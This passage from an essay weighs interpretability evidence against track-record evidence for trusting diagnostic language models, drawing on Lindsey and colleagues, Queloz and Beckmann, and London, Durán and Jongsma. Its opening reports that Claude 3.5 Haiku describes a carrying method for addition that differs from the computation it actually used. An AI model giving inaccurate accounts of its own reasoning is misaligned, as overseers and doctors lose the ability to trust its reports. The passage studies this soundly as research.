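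Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. The answer is right and the explanation describes a valid method, but the model used a different one.

Queloz and Beckmann also describe an experiment on GPT-2, an early language model. Software searched for a small set of connections, called a circuit, that could perform a task with all the others switched off. It then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. In twenty searches, it found several circuits with little overlap, each able to perform the task alone.

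Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject two common inferences. If a sound circuit is inactive in some cases, researchers can't conclude that the model's answers in those cases have no sound basis, because another circuit may have taken over. Nor does a crude shortcut's contribution to an answer show that the whole process is unsound. For example, the estimate of "around 92" is crude, but combined with the last digit it gives the right sum.

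Both points are convincing, and they make it harder to show that a model follows a clinician's steps. If suppressing the pre-eclampsia features had left the answer unchanged, the model might still have used the diagnosis on the first run and a direct link on the second. The published result avoids this problem because the answer did change. But in another patient's case, a direct link might determine the answer even while the pre-eclampsia features are active. To generalize beyond one case, researchers would have to repeat the suppression on many patients' cases and report how often the answer changes as the clinical account predicts.

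According to Queloz and Beckmann, such a claim requires that the model contain sound circuitry for the task, meaning internal structure that mirrors the relevant facts about the disease. The case must activate this circuitry, the model must apply it correctly, and it must control the answer. A claim about more than one answer must also state the range of cases in which these conditions hold.

### Does a reliable model need a clinician's steps?

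Some philosophers think medicine can do without this kind of evidence. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about a system's accuracy than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that a doctor can justifiably trust an opaque system if there is good evidence that it reliably gives correct results, such as validation tests and a record of successful use.

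Bassett and colleagues' study offers some evidence of this kind. All ten models scored higher on average than the diagnoses recorded by the hospital's wards. That comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use such a model than the correlation between diagnoses and rationales. But the averages don't show which answers to trust. By the jury's uncalibrated scores, between 10% and 18% of each model's answers posed a serious safety risk, and a doctor treating a patient needs to know whether the answer for that patient is one of them.

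Queloz and Beckmann press this objection, arguing that a model could score 95% on a benchmark largely through shortcuts. Even a record of accuracy in real hospitals helps only if the past cases resemble the current one, and doctors often consult the model because a case is unusual. Which past cases resemble it depends on the cause of the patient's illness, which the doctor is still trying to find. Suppose a model has been right about 95% of patients with lupus and 60% of those with drug reactions. If a doctor can't tell which condition her patient has, she doesn't know which figure applies.

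As a partial answer, London, Durán and Jongsma could suggest that the hospital sort past cases by what doctors see before the diagnosis, for example by grouping all patients with a rash, fever and joint pain. If the model was right in 85% of those cases, that figure applies to the new patient whichever disease she has. This works well for common combinations of symptoms, but not for one so rare that the hospital has seen it only twice.

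Looking inside the model doesn't fully solve the problem of new cases either. Queloz and Beckmann's own evidence shows that a circuit which controls the answer in the cases researchers have studied may be inactive or overridden in the next one, although they want trust to rest on something that persists from case to case. Extending a finding about a circuit to a new patient also requires judging which cases are similar. Internal evidence can still add to a track record, because researchers can sometimes check which features are active for the new patient, whereas a track record covers only other patients.

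Neither side in this dispute requires the model to follow a clinician's steps. London, Durán and Jongsma ask whether the model is reliable, and Queloz and Beckmann ask whether its circuitry mirrors the disease. A model could meet both standards with a method no doctor uses, just as Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly without carrying the one.
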